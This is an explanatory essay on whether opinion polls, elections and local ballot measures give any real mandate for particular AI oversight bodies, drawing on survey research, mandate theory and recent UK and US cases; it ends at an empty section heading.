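# Does public opinion give any real mandate for particular AI oversight institutions?

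## Who oversees AI, and how the public is asked about it

AI oversight means setting rules for artificial intelligence systems and the companies that build them, checking whether the companies follow those rules, and enforcing them. An oversight institution is a body with authority to do some of that work, and it can be a government agency, a company board, a group of auditors or an international organisation. Several now exist, and over the same years pollsters in many countries have asked people whether they want AI regulated, and by whom. Most people want it regulated, so supporters of a particular institution can claim public backing. To judge that claim, readers need to know where the institutions came from and exactly what the pollsters asked.

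### The institutions on offer

A public regulator is a government body with legal power over companies. One example is the European AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models in the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the office inside one of its own departments through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). It did this "as a matter of urgency", before the European Parliament and the member governments had formally adopted the AI Act, which the office now helps to enforce.

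Under self-governance, AI companies write and enforce their own rules. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy ties safety precautions to how capable the company's models become, and the company can amend it. Meta went further and created a separate body, the Oversight Board, to review its decisions about what people can post on Facebook and Instagram. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) treats that board as a proof of concept for independent expert bodies in technology. But Rose once worked on governance at Meta, and ruling on posts is a different job from checking an AI model before its release.

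Private auditors and expert bodies are separate from both the government and the companies. METR, an American nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous new AI models are, grew out of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, in 2023. Its founders decided to create it, and its access to unreleased models depends largely on what the companies agree to show it.

The international example is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established by resolution in 2025. According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, governments in the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel publishes an annual assessment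 of the evidence and has no power to make or enforce rules, so it is an oversight institution only in a loose sense.

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Snohomish County, Washington, held one in the spring of 2026 on how the county government should use AI. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the elected county council passed a resolution of support, and Civic Genius, a nonprofit, mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and drew a representative sample from the replies. The League reports that the assembly had 40 members, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29. KNKX is a public radio station whose reporting on city staff using ChatGPT helped prompt the assembly. The members passed 35 recommendations,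 each with at least 80% support, which the council may adopt or reject.

Elected politicians helped create some of these bodies, but voters never decided whether any of them should exist or what form they should take. In December 2025 Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) noted that California's voters could become the first in the country to decide on initiatives regulating AI. Two proposals from one resident, Alexander Oldham, would have created new regulators. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* describes an independent commission with power to license new AI capabilities, audit companies and fine them. The California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026) adds that it would have had seven appointed members, and that Oldham needed 546,651 signatures to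 put it on the ballot. The second proposal, which Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* summarises, would have put a similar commission inside the state's Department of Justice. The state cleared both for signature gathering in early February 2026, but both were withdrawn on 26 February, so neither reached a vote.

American voters have decided directly on a related issue, the development of data centers, which house the computers that run AI. On 3 November 2026 towns and counties held 41 ballot measures on data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side favouring limits won 40 of them. Two of the measures settled who decides. In Grove City, Ohio, the town's voters must now approve any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or takes over half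 a million gallons of water daily. Janesville, Wisconsin, adopted a similar rule for one site if the project costs more than $450 million. In both places voters gave themselves authority over land, power and water, but not over what a company trains in the building or who checks the result.

### How researchers ask

Evidence of public opinion on the institutions themselves has to come from surveys. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, draws on a database of some 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. The questions come in a handful of formats, and much of the apparent disagreement between polls comes from comparing questions asked in different formats.

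The simplest format is the agree/disagree question, which measures how many people accept a single statement or proposal. Pollsters can use it to learn whether most people find an option tolerable, but not which option they prefer, because a respondent can agree with all of them. Dreksler and colleagues cite an October 2022 survey of several countries in which 70% agreed that industry, government and existing regulators should regulate AI together, 67% that government and existing regulators should, 67% that a dedicated independent AI regulator should, and 64% that the industry should. These shares add up to 268%, so if the same people judged all four proposals, the average respondent endorsed between two and three competing regulators, and at least 31% endorsed both the independent regulator and the industry.

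A pick-one question makes respondents choose between possible overseers. In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked American voters whether government should regulate AI or industry should regulate itself. The poll was sponsored by the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates stricter AI rules. Government got 57%, self-regulation got 18%, and 26% were unsure. In another YouGov poll for the same sponsor that month, 82% of voters agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate their own industry. Many people seem to reject the companies as regulators without choosing the government instead. The format is limited by the options it offers. With only two, a respondent who would have preferred an outside body of scientists has to pick one of them or give no preference.

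Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which Americans could choose from a list the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. These figures rank the options by popularity but don't show anyone's first choice, since a third pick counts as much as a first. More than half of respondents didn't include independent experts among their three. "Independent experts" also describes a kind of person, and the question doesn't specify who would appoint or pay them, or whether companies would have to obey them.

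In trust ratings, people report their confidence in each actor separately. These ratings are useful for tracking an institution's reputation over time but are poor evidence about who should hold power. In the October 2022 survey, respondents had slightly less confidence in the American government to govern AI than in technology companies. Nine months later, voters in the YouGov poll preferred government regulation to self-regulation by about three to one. These results are compatible, since a person may think little of the government and still think that a company should not regulate itself. In the 2022 survey, 47% of respondents also expressed high or complete confidence in security and defence forces, the same share as for national universities. That may reflect the general standing of soldiers more than any view about AI.

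Researchers can also run experiments inside a survey by randomly assigning people different versions of a question or proposal and comparing their answers. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the difference between the versions. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Experiments are the best way to find out whether people care about who oversees AI when they also have to weigh what the overseer may do. But the choices are hypothetical, so respondents don't have to live with the results, and researchers can vary only the features they have thought of.

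In all of these formats, people will answer questions on which they have no view. In 2022, 12% of Britons polled by Ipsos claimed to know at least a fair amount about a politician the company had made up. A "don't know" option lets such people avoid giving an opinion, but Dreksler and colleagues found that only 11% of the AI questions in their database offered one. They recommend offering it more often, and note that surveys seldom tell people what a policy would cost or what they would have to give up for it.

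### Why wording and sponsor belong with every figure

Small changes in the wording of a poll question can change the results a lot. In January 2023, 55% of Americans supported and 41% opposed a federal agency for AI modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Three months later, another poll reported 70% support for a similar agency. Random error in a sample of a thousand people is about three points either way, so chance can't explain a 15-point gap. The 70% included people who only leaned towards yes, and interest in AI was rising fast that spring, so the two numbers alone don't show how much of the gap is a real change in opinion. A cleaner comparison comes from a 2021 survey in which the same people were asked about both government regulation of AI and careful management of AI. Support for regulation was far lower, so citing support for careful management as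 evidence that people want a regulator would misreport their answers.

A poll's sponsor matters because it chooses the questions and decides which answers to publish. In medicine, Dreksler and colleagues note, industry-funded studies reach pro-industry conclusions more often than other studies do. Sponsors of AI polls can have political interests too. Navigator Research is a progressive polling project that also publishes guidance on political messaging, and the AI Policy Institute wants more regulation. Some of the Institute's questions give an argument for and an argument against a policy before asking for an opinion, and the balance of those arguments can change the result. The figures may still be accurate, but a finding is more trustworthy when pollsters with different interests have reached it using different wording.

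### Support for oversight in general

The broad wish for oversight passes that test. Navigator Research found in October 2026 that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology. In June 2026 Rose cited polling in which nearly eight in ten Americans called it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. Other pollsters and polls in other countries have found similar results. In a British poll by Ipsos in September 2023, 60% thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI and 3% thought it was doing too much. Dreksler and colleagues observe that when a survey finds less than a majority for regulation, supporters usually still outnumber opponents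 and many people take neither side.

"More regulation" is a vague phrase, because respondents can favor it without knowing how much regulation exists now or having a regulator in mind. In Navigator's poll, two-thirds of the public wanted more regulation, but none of the regulators whose results Navigator reported was picked by half, even though each person could pick three.

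## What a mandate is, and how it differs from a favourable poll

A mandate is authority to do a specific thing that the public gives through a choice that a constitution, statute or charter has already left to them. The authority has to be specific because otherwise nobody could tell whether the holder had gone beyond it. A poll about AI regulators gives no mandate, because no rule leaves the decision to the respondents and nobody has to act on their answers.

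### Popularity, consent and legitimacy

A proposal can be very popular and have no authority behind it. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank that studies AI and society, surveyed 1,928 UK adults. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker 2025), an article by one of the institute's directors, reports that 89% thought it important that AI is regulated independently. The results appeared a day after the technology minister had effectively dismissed a general AI bill (Hersey 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*). The minister had gone against public opinion, but the respondents had no power to instruct her.

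People may also acquiesce, which means putting up with an arrangement they never chose. Anthropic, for example, can amend its Responsible Scaling Policy without asking the people who use Claude. Their continued use is weak evidence that they approve of the policy, because many of them have probably never heard of it.

Consent comes closer to a mandate than a favourable poll does, because it transfers authority, but people can consent only on their own behalf. When a company lets METR test an unreleased model, METR gains permission to examine that company's model but not a competitor's. A mandate binds even those who voted against it, so it needs a procedure in which they had a fair chance of winning.

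Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions, and a mandate is only one possible source of it. British judges are unelected, yet they may rightly rule against what most people want. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an institution has that right, and the belief can be mistaken. If a man in a stolen police uniform ordered drivers to pull over, a survey could measure how many believed he had the right to stop them, but not whether he had it.

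### What an election can authorise

General elections bind everyone, and the winners regularly claim a mandate for their policies. The American political scientist Robert Dahl attacked those claims in his lectures *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* (1988) and his article "Myth of the Presidential Mandate" (1990). He accepted that a presidential election gives the winner legal authority and reveals whom the largest group of voters wanted as president. Believers in the mandate add that a clear majority chose the winner because of the winner's policies and want those policies carried out, so the president should prevail when Congress disagrees. Dahl objected that an election result can't show why people voted as they did, because a ballot records only a name. The same result could come from enthusiasm for the winner's programme or from dislike of the other candidate.

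After the 1980 election, the incoming vice-president announced a mandate for peace, prosperity and hope, among other things. Ronald Reagan had won 50.9% of the vote, and many of his voters cared more about removing Jimmy Carter than about electing Reagan.

Stanley Kelley, a political scientist whose book *Interpreting Elections* (1983) Dahl relied on, thought that surveys could show which policies voters had wanted when they elected a president. Dahl granted that this was possible in principle but doubted that it would help many presidents. The first systematic study of an election using scientific surveys covered the 1940 election and came out in 1948, whereas presidents claim their mandates within days. Kelley's own results were also discouraging. Lyndon Johnson won by a landslide in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972, and large majorities of the people who cared about certain issues agreed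 with the winner on them. But no more than 21% of respondents named any one of those policies as a reason to like either man or his party.

Dahl concluded that an election gives a president the right "to try to gain the adoption, by constitutional means," of the policies he favours. Members of Congress get the same right from their own elections. A president could therefore say that voters had entitled him to propose an AI licensing agency, and perhaps that most of them liked the idea, but not that they had instructed him to create one.

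Elections sometimes come closer to deciding a particular question. Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Bank of the United States in 1832, and the bank's survival became the main issue in that year's presidential election. Even some of his opponents privately regarded his victory as something like popular approval of the veto. No AI regulator has yet been the main issue in a national election.

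The British doctrine of the manifesto answers Dahl better than anything in American practice. A party publishes its programme before the election, and if it wins, it may carry the programme out. Since 1945, the unelected House of Lords has followed a convention of not voting down government bills that fulfil a manifesto promise. Under this doctrine, nobody needs to know why people voted as they did. The manifesto works like the terms of an offer, which bind those who accept it even if they did not read all of them.

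Winning an election on a manifesto is a good argument that the government may act on it, but a poor one that voters wanted every policy in it, because they couldn't reject individual policies. The mandate doctrine also restricts governments. In Kelley's formulation, they should not make major innovations, except in emergencies, until voters have had a chance to consider them in an election. A government that created a powerful AI regulator after a campaign in which nobody had mentioned one would fail this test, however well the idea polled.

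Other political scientists have studied what politicians believe voters meant, rather than what voters actually meant. Peterson, Grossback and colleagues (2003), in *Congressional Response to Mandate Elections*, were sceptical that these beliefs are accurate but argued that politicians act on them anyway because they can't wait for careful research. Grossback, Peterson and Stimson (2005), in *Comparing Competing Theories on the Causes of Mandate Perceptions*, looked for this behaviour in every Congress since 1960. They measured how often each member normally voted on the liberal side, and counted a member as reacting to a mandate if his or her votes after the election moved unusually far from that norm towards the winning side. Members responded more to signs that public opinion had moved than to a president's claim to have a mandate. The team's earlier work had identified three mandate elections,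 those of 1964, 1980 and 1994. Congress learned little from Nixon's 1972 landslide because everyone already knew that he was popular.

On this view, a mandate exists when politicians react as if there were one, whatever voters intended. A winner still can't create one just by claiming it. Grossback, Peterson and Stimson (2007) found in *Electoral Mandates in American Politics* that agreement about a mandate follows real sweeping victories. History News Network's *The Elusive Mandate for Republicans* reports their conclusion that both parties have to interpret the result in the same way.

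Research by Grossback and colleagues explains how a belief about the public gives some politicians momentum and makes others retreat. It could well explain how an AI agency is created one day. They use the word "mandate" for something closer to a perceived mandate, though, and the difference matters most when politicians are wrong. If legislators misread an election and then create an agency, their vote gives it lawful powers, but the voters still haven't asked for it. A sweeping victory is also an imprecise signal. It may persuade Congress that the country has moved left or right, which settles very little about whether auditors or a federal commission should inspect AI models.

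### The argument for a mandate

Supporters of a particular AI oversight institution could argue as follows:

1. People want AI overseen.
2. They prefer one institution to its rivals.
3. The preference survives changes of wording, options and stated costs.
4. It weighs enough with them to matter politically.
5. They expressed it through a procedure entitled to bind.

Therefore that institution has a mandate.

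An institution that satisfied all five premises would have a very strong claim to a mandate. But the premises may be too strict, since many undisputed mandates would not satisfy all of them.

Someone who wants no oversight at all might still choose between two overseers, as an opponent of income tax might still vote on the rate. A binding vote could therefore pick one regulator over another even in a country that would rather have neither. But it would authorise only the choice between them, unless the ballot also let people reject both. So a mandate for an institution to exist requires either premise 1, that the public wants some oversight, or a vote in which "none of these" was an option and lost. Supporters can easily meet this requirement, because polls in many countries support premise 1.

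Premise 2 looks easier to give up. Citizens who ratify a constitution vote yes or no, without ranking it against the alternatives. If it wins, it has a mandate, even if half of those who voted yes would have preferred a different draft. In the same way, a public that could live with either a new agency or a panel of auditors might authorise whichever one appeared on the ballot. This reasoning works for a vote on a single proposal, but it doesn't help anyone who argues from polls. When the same respondents accept several competing regulators, their acceptance supports each equally. At most they have agreed that somebody should choose, and any authority they have conferred belongs to whoever chooses.

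A supporter who relies on polls needs premise 3, but one who can point to a referendum doesn't, even though wording affects the results of both. Campaigners fight over a referendum question because its wording matters, yet nobody annuls the result on the grounds that a different question would have produced another one. The authorities fix the text beforehand, both sides campaign on it, and it then defines what the voters have authorised. A pollster chooses a wording alone, and another pollster can soon publish a different result, as happened with the two polls on a federal AI agency in 2023. If people's answers depend on the phrasing, none of the versions has a special claim to be the public's decision.

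A referendum can confer a mandate without premise 4, but a claim that rests on a general election needs it. The best reason to abandon the premise is that democratic votes are usually counted without measuring how strongly people feel, so a majority that cares only a little still wins a referendum. In a general election, however, each person has one vote to cover every issue, and a preference that never affects that vote does not affect the result. This is why Kelley's figure of 21% did so much damage to the claims of Johnson and Nixon. The weight voters give an issue also affects whether politicians respond. According to Good Authority, a political science website, Grossback and colleagues hold that members of Congress see a mandate when they believe that voters have issued a clear instruction and will punish them for ignoring it.

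Without premise 5, a poll could confer a mandate by itself. This has some merit, because a good sample includes people who never vote, and a poll can ask about one policy at a time, which a general election can't. A poll may well describe the public more accurately than the election does. But even a perfectly accurate poll gives the people on the losing side no reason to obey. Most of them had no chance to answer, and those who did were not told that they were deciding anything. Nor does any rule determine which poll counts, or when the matter is closed. If 60% of people backed a new regulator in January and 45% backed it in June, it would be absurd to say that the regulator had its powers in the spring and lost them in the summer. Voting procedures avoid this because their rules set in advance when a decision is final and how people can reverse it.

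The most reasonable compromise is Kelley's, in which the election supplies the authority and surveys show what the voters wanted. It keeps premise 5 but allows a general election to satisfy it. A newly elected government with solid polling in favour of a particular regulator could then claim a mandate to create it, and whether the claim held would depend on premises 2, 3 and 4.

### Labour's promise of binding rules

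Britain has come closer than most countries to voting on AI oversight in a general election. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won with about a third of the votes and nearly two-thirds of the seats. Under the manifesto doctrine, this satisfies premise 5 for the regulation Labour promised, because voters could read the pledge beforehand and the election entitled the winner to govern.

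Labour has not introduced the bill. At the start of 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the government would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". In December 2025 Liz Kendall, the science and technology secretary, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill", as Parker reported. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in 2026, and his government disbanded Kendall's old department, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026).

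At the Labour Party conference in September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His reason, Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, was that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop an advanced language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer Breese consulted, thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the material's owners, but that is not a ban on developing the model.

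On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that he wanted to start a new conversation about AI. He proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies (Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). But he wants international agreement before a British AI law. He hopes to get it at a G20 summit of major economies in November 2027, and the government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A week after the hearing, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

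Britain's AI Security Institute is a well-regarded government testing body, but it has no power to compel anyone. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of MPs from three parties, describes the institute as dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation and says it is not a regulator. The committee found that the country had no legislative framework for the most advanced AI and no power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for dedicated legislation in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), where it criticised the lack of a single body to coordinate the existing regulators. The government replied in November by stressing the role of those regulators.

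Ministers may still deliver part of the promise in another way. In October the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Burnham has acknowledged that this bill doesn't fully deal with AI. The clause would also give ministers broad discretion, whereas the manifesto promised binding rules for the companies, so someone who voted for those rules might have doubts about giving ministers that discretion.

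Labour's critics can fairly say that it has failed to keep a promise, but this is different from exceeding or defying a mandate. Under the manifesto doctrine a winning party *may* do what it promised, but voters cannot force it to, though they can vote it out. Some would defend the ministers by citing the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, who argued that a representative should not sacrifice independent judgement to public opinion. Reynolds's worry about access to new models is at least a judgement about the national interest. The researchers who study politicians' perceptions would probably see no mandate here, since ministers who feared punishment at the polls would hardly have waited this long.

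Even if Labour had kept its promise in full, it would not have established a mandate for any particular regulator. The pledge identified the companies that would face binding rules but not who would write or enforce them. Labour could have honoured it by creating a new agency, giving legal powers to the AI Security Institute, or having the existing regulators share the work. The election gave Labour authority to legislate but left the choice of institution to ministers and Parliament.

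### Forty-one votes on data centers

The American votes of 3 November 2026 are the clearest case of a real mandate connected with AI. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centers. A few weeks later, voters in Conneaut, one of the Ohio towns with a measure on the ballot, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Trapnell (2026) reports both results in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Poll respondents and voters may have held much the same opinions, but only the Conneaut voters were deciding what the law would be.

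Dahl's objection does not apply to a vote like this one. He doubted that anyone could infer a policy from the choice of a candidate, but in Conneaut people voted on the policy itself. Yes voters authorised the same ban whether they voted that way because of their electricity bills or because they hate technology companies.

However, not all 41 measures conferred authority. Bonatesta counts nine as non-binding, two opposing data centers and seven supporting them. Their results are closer to an official poll with a very large sample. Among the others, voters approved five complete bans, twelve partial ones and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. They also refused some permissions, such as in Wilmington, Ohio, where they rejected four proposals to rezone residential land for data centers, leaving the existing rules in place. The exception to the pattern was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters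 rejected a new review requirement for large developments.

Voters' reasons matter when someone extends the result to a different question, such as who should oversee AI. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, emphasises energy bills and local control, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, found anger over utility costs and pollution. These complaints are all about living near a data center, and a person could have every one of them and still be content for AI companies to regulate themselves. Some voters may also have wanted to slow AI down, but the vote counts don't show how many.

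Even if every voter in Conneaut had meant the ban as a demand for a national AI regulator, the vote would not have given such a regulator a mandate. A mandate covers only what the voters have the power to decide, and Conneaut's voters could decide what people build within the town's boundaries. The two California initiatives withdrawn in February would have gone further, because each named a commission, listed its powers and would have gone to a statewide yes-or-no vote. If either had passed, an AI oversight institution would have satisfied premise 5 without relying on polls.

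## Do people have a preference about who oversees AI?

Premise 2 of the argument for a mandate is that people prefer one oversight institution to the alternatives. Polls nearly always produce a ranking, but it is evidence of a preference only if the respondents had a view. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that many people answer poll questions without having one.

### Answers from people without a view

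The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had guessed. If some people had a settled view and everyone else guessed, then only 6 in 20 had a settled view, and 7 of the other 14 repeated their earlier answer by chance. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

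A non-attitude is an answer from someone who held no view before the interviewer asked. The least stable answers in Converse's study came from a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and utilities. He suspected that this was an issue the typical citizen had not considered before and would "never think about again except when being interviewed".

Converse also tested whether people were guessing. If those who switched sides between the first and second interviews were guessing, their second answers should not help predict their third. On housing and utilities, the second answers had almost no predictive value. This is a problem for premise 2, because asking whether government or business should run the power company is a lot like asking which should regulate AI.

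In 1980 George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati published a simpler test. They asked people whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that Bishop's team had made up. About a third of respondents gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

An unstable answer doesn't prove that a person has no opinion, however. Someone whose views haven't changed may answer a vague question differently if the word "government" makes him think of food inspectors one year and the tax office the next. People can also respond sensibly to an unfamiliar question by applying a general outlook. A woman who distrusts large companies can oppose letting them audit their own AI even if she has never heard of AI auditing. Non-attitudes are therefore a matter of degree, and we need evidence specific to AI to tell whether answers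 about its oversight are mostly guesses.

### Trusting none of the above

Researchers can test whether people have a preference by letting them reject every candidate overseer. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), of RAND, an American research organisation, did this in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. They surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the adult population. They first asked how important it was that a responsible entity, "such as the U.S. government or a non-profit organization", should monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Of the respondents, 48% rated it 10 out of 10, and 78% rated it 6 or higher.

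They then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options, in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". More people chose "none of the above" than any other answer.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as the answer of people who had no opinion or preferred not to give one. Their statistical analysis, which compares the people who chose each of the other options with those who chose "none of the above", offers some support for this. Respondents who attached more importance to American leadership in AI were more likely to choose every one of the other options, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports from the same survey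 that people who knew AI better cared more about that leadership. The odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above" were nearly three times as high for people in households earning at least $100,000 as for people in the poorest households. We would expect both patterns if "none of the above" mostly attracted people who had given the subject little thought.

Some people probably meant "none of the above" literally, though. The list left out independent experts, the group that Americans in Navigator Research's October 2026 poll trusted most to regulate AI. It also left out non-profit organisations, although the earlier question had just given them as an example of a suitable overseer. Respondents who wanted a non-profit in charge had no obvious option, nor did those who thought nobody should operate systems more capable than people. "None of the above" therefore combines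 people with no view and those who disliked the whole list, and we can't tell them apart from the published results. Neither group is evidence for premise 2, because neither preferred any of the listed institutions.

Among respondents who chose an institution, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues find this striking, since 72% of the same sample had rated American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. The two answers can be consistent, because someone may want American companies to build the best models and several countries to oversee them. But the word "partnership" also appeals to people with no firm view, because it lets them avoid choosing between the parties.

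Respondents' choices also varied with how important they thought it was to monitor AI. With each extra point of importance, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rather than "none of the above" rose by about 23%, the odds of choosing the US government rose by about 12%, and the odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9%. People who care more about monitoring seem, sensibly, to want someone other than the companies to have control.

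A bigger difficulty is that the survey asked who should "manage and operate" advanced AI, which is different from overseeing it. An airline operates its planes, but an aviation authority decides whether they may fly. A respondent who wanted Google to run its own models under strict government inspection could consistently answer "private firms", and would then look like an opponent of public regulation. Sargent and colleagues chose "manage and operate" because they thought people would find it easier to picture than the design of a regulatory system, and because some policy proposals would limit who may run the most powerful models. Those are fair reasons, but they still present the result as showing who should *oversee* advanced AI.

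Their paper also makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. In explaining the survey's design, it says the public holds strong views about which institutions are desirable, but its summary says preferences about institutions are less settled than attitudes to oversight itself. The evidence fits the summary better. Almost half the sample gave oversight the highest possible rating, but when asked who should be in charge, respondents most often chose nobody on the list.

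### Choosing between whole proposals

A list of institutions also makes it hard to tell how much the choice matters to people, because they have nothing to weigh it against. Conjoint experiments are better at this. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) sets out the version many political scientists now use, in which respondents see two proposals side by side, with randomly varied features, and choose one.

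Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal for regulating AI aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, would be developed by either government authorities or technology firms, and would apply either nationally or internationally. Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. A short text before each group of three described the benefits and the risks.

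Like the RAND question, this one doesn't quite measure who people want to oversee AI. It asks who would *develop* the regulation, and someone could want the government to write the rules and independent auditors to check compliance. "Government authorities" could also mean a parliament, a ministry or a new agency. The experiment can therefore test the broad choice between public rules and self-governance, but not a preference for one public institution over another.

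Before seeing the pairs, respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28, and it was above the midpoint in all seven countries, from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. This is more good evidence for premise 1.

People picked proposals aimed at safety 12.5 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They favoured government over firms by only 2.9 points, and international over national regulation by the same margin. With this many choices, chance is very unlikely to explain either of the smaller gaps. But both are small, and what we can infer from them about people's preferences depends on a detail of the design.

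### What a gap of three points means

Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals. The survey software never paired identical proposals, so each could appear beside seven others. Three of those seven had the same developer for the rules, so the developer was the same in about 43% of pairs.

In those cases, a respondent couldn't express any preference about the developer. If both proposals gave the job to the government, one government proposal won and the other lost. Such pairs pull the results for both options towards 50% and make the gap between them look smaller than people's actual preference. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, warns more generally that the standard average mixes people's preferences with effects of how the researchers put the pairs together.

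The effect is easy to remove. Let *p* be the share of choices that government won when the other proposal gave the job to firms. The marginal mean for government, which is the share of all government proposals that people chose, is then

3/7 × 50% + 4/7 × *p*

and the marginal mean for firms is

3/7 × 50% + 4/7 × (100% − *p*).

Subtracting one from the other leaves a gap of 4/7 × (2*p* − 100%). Lundgren and Tallberg's exact estimate of the gap is 2.86 points, so when people had to choose between a government proposal and a firms' proposal, they chose the government's about 52.5% of the time (*p*). The same calculation gives 52.6% for international over national regulation and 60.9% for safety over innovation.

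Applying it to each country's results gives these shares of choices, counting only pairs in which the two proposals differed on the feature.

| Country | Government over firms | International over national | Safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 47.7% | 54.0% | 58.1% |
| China | 59.1% | 46.5% | 51.1% |
| Germany | 55.0% | 53.6% | 68.4% |
| India | 51.4% | 54.7% | 52.7% |
| South Africa | 47.4% | 56.1% | 62.4% |
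| United Kingdom | 54.5% | 52.9% | 69.5% |
| United States | 52.5% | 50.3% | 64.7% |
| All seven | 52.5% | 52.6% | 60.9% |

Brazilians leaned slightly towards the firms. South Africans leaned the same way by about the same amount, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no preference, partly because the researchers had to weight the few respondents with little education very heavily, some counting for sixteen people each. Indians showed no clear preference between government and firms, and Americans showed none between national and international rules. The Chinese preferred national rules. China's 59.1% is the strongest preference for government in the experiment, though people in a one-party state may be wary of telling a survey that companies would do better than the authorities.

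The subject of the regulation mattered too. Government won 54.0% of the relevant choices about policing and 53.0% of those about warfare, but only 50.5% of those about the workplace, indistinguishable from a tie. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept a larger role for companies at work because companies are the main users of AI there. If so, this weakens the case for public regulators. Police forces and armies are arms of the state, so in those two cases people were mostly choosing who would write rules for the government. The workplace is the closest of the three cases to AI companies regulating themselves, and people showed no clear preference there about who should regulate.

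Two further results suggest that the preference for government was weak even where it existed. Respondents chose the first proposal shown 55.8% of the time. This doesn't bias the estimates, because government and firms were equally likely to come first, but it means that appearing first helped a proposal more than having the government behind it. The 55.8% could be produced by respondents automatically picking the first proposal in about one choice in nine. Excluding those choices would raise the government's share only from 52.5% to 52.8%, so careless answering of this kind can't be hiding a strong preference.

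The gap in favour of government also depended on the order of the topics. It was 4.0 points larger when a topic came second than when it came first, and 2.9 points larger when it came third. If the average over all three positions was 2.86 points, the gap in the first topic people saw must have been only about half a point. People may have formed a view as they thought about the proposals, or they may have settled on a rule of thumb to get through the remaining questions. Either way, most of the preference appeared during the interview.

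### An indifferent public or a divided one

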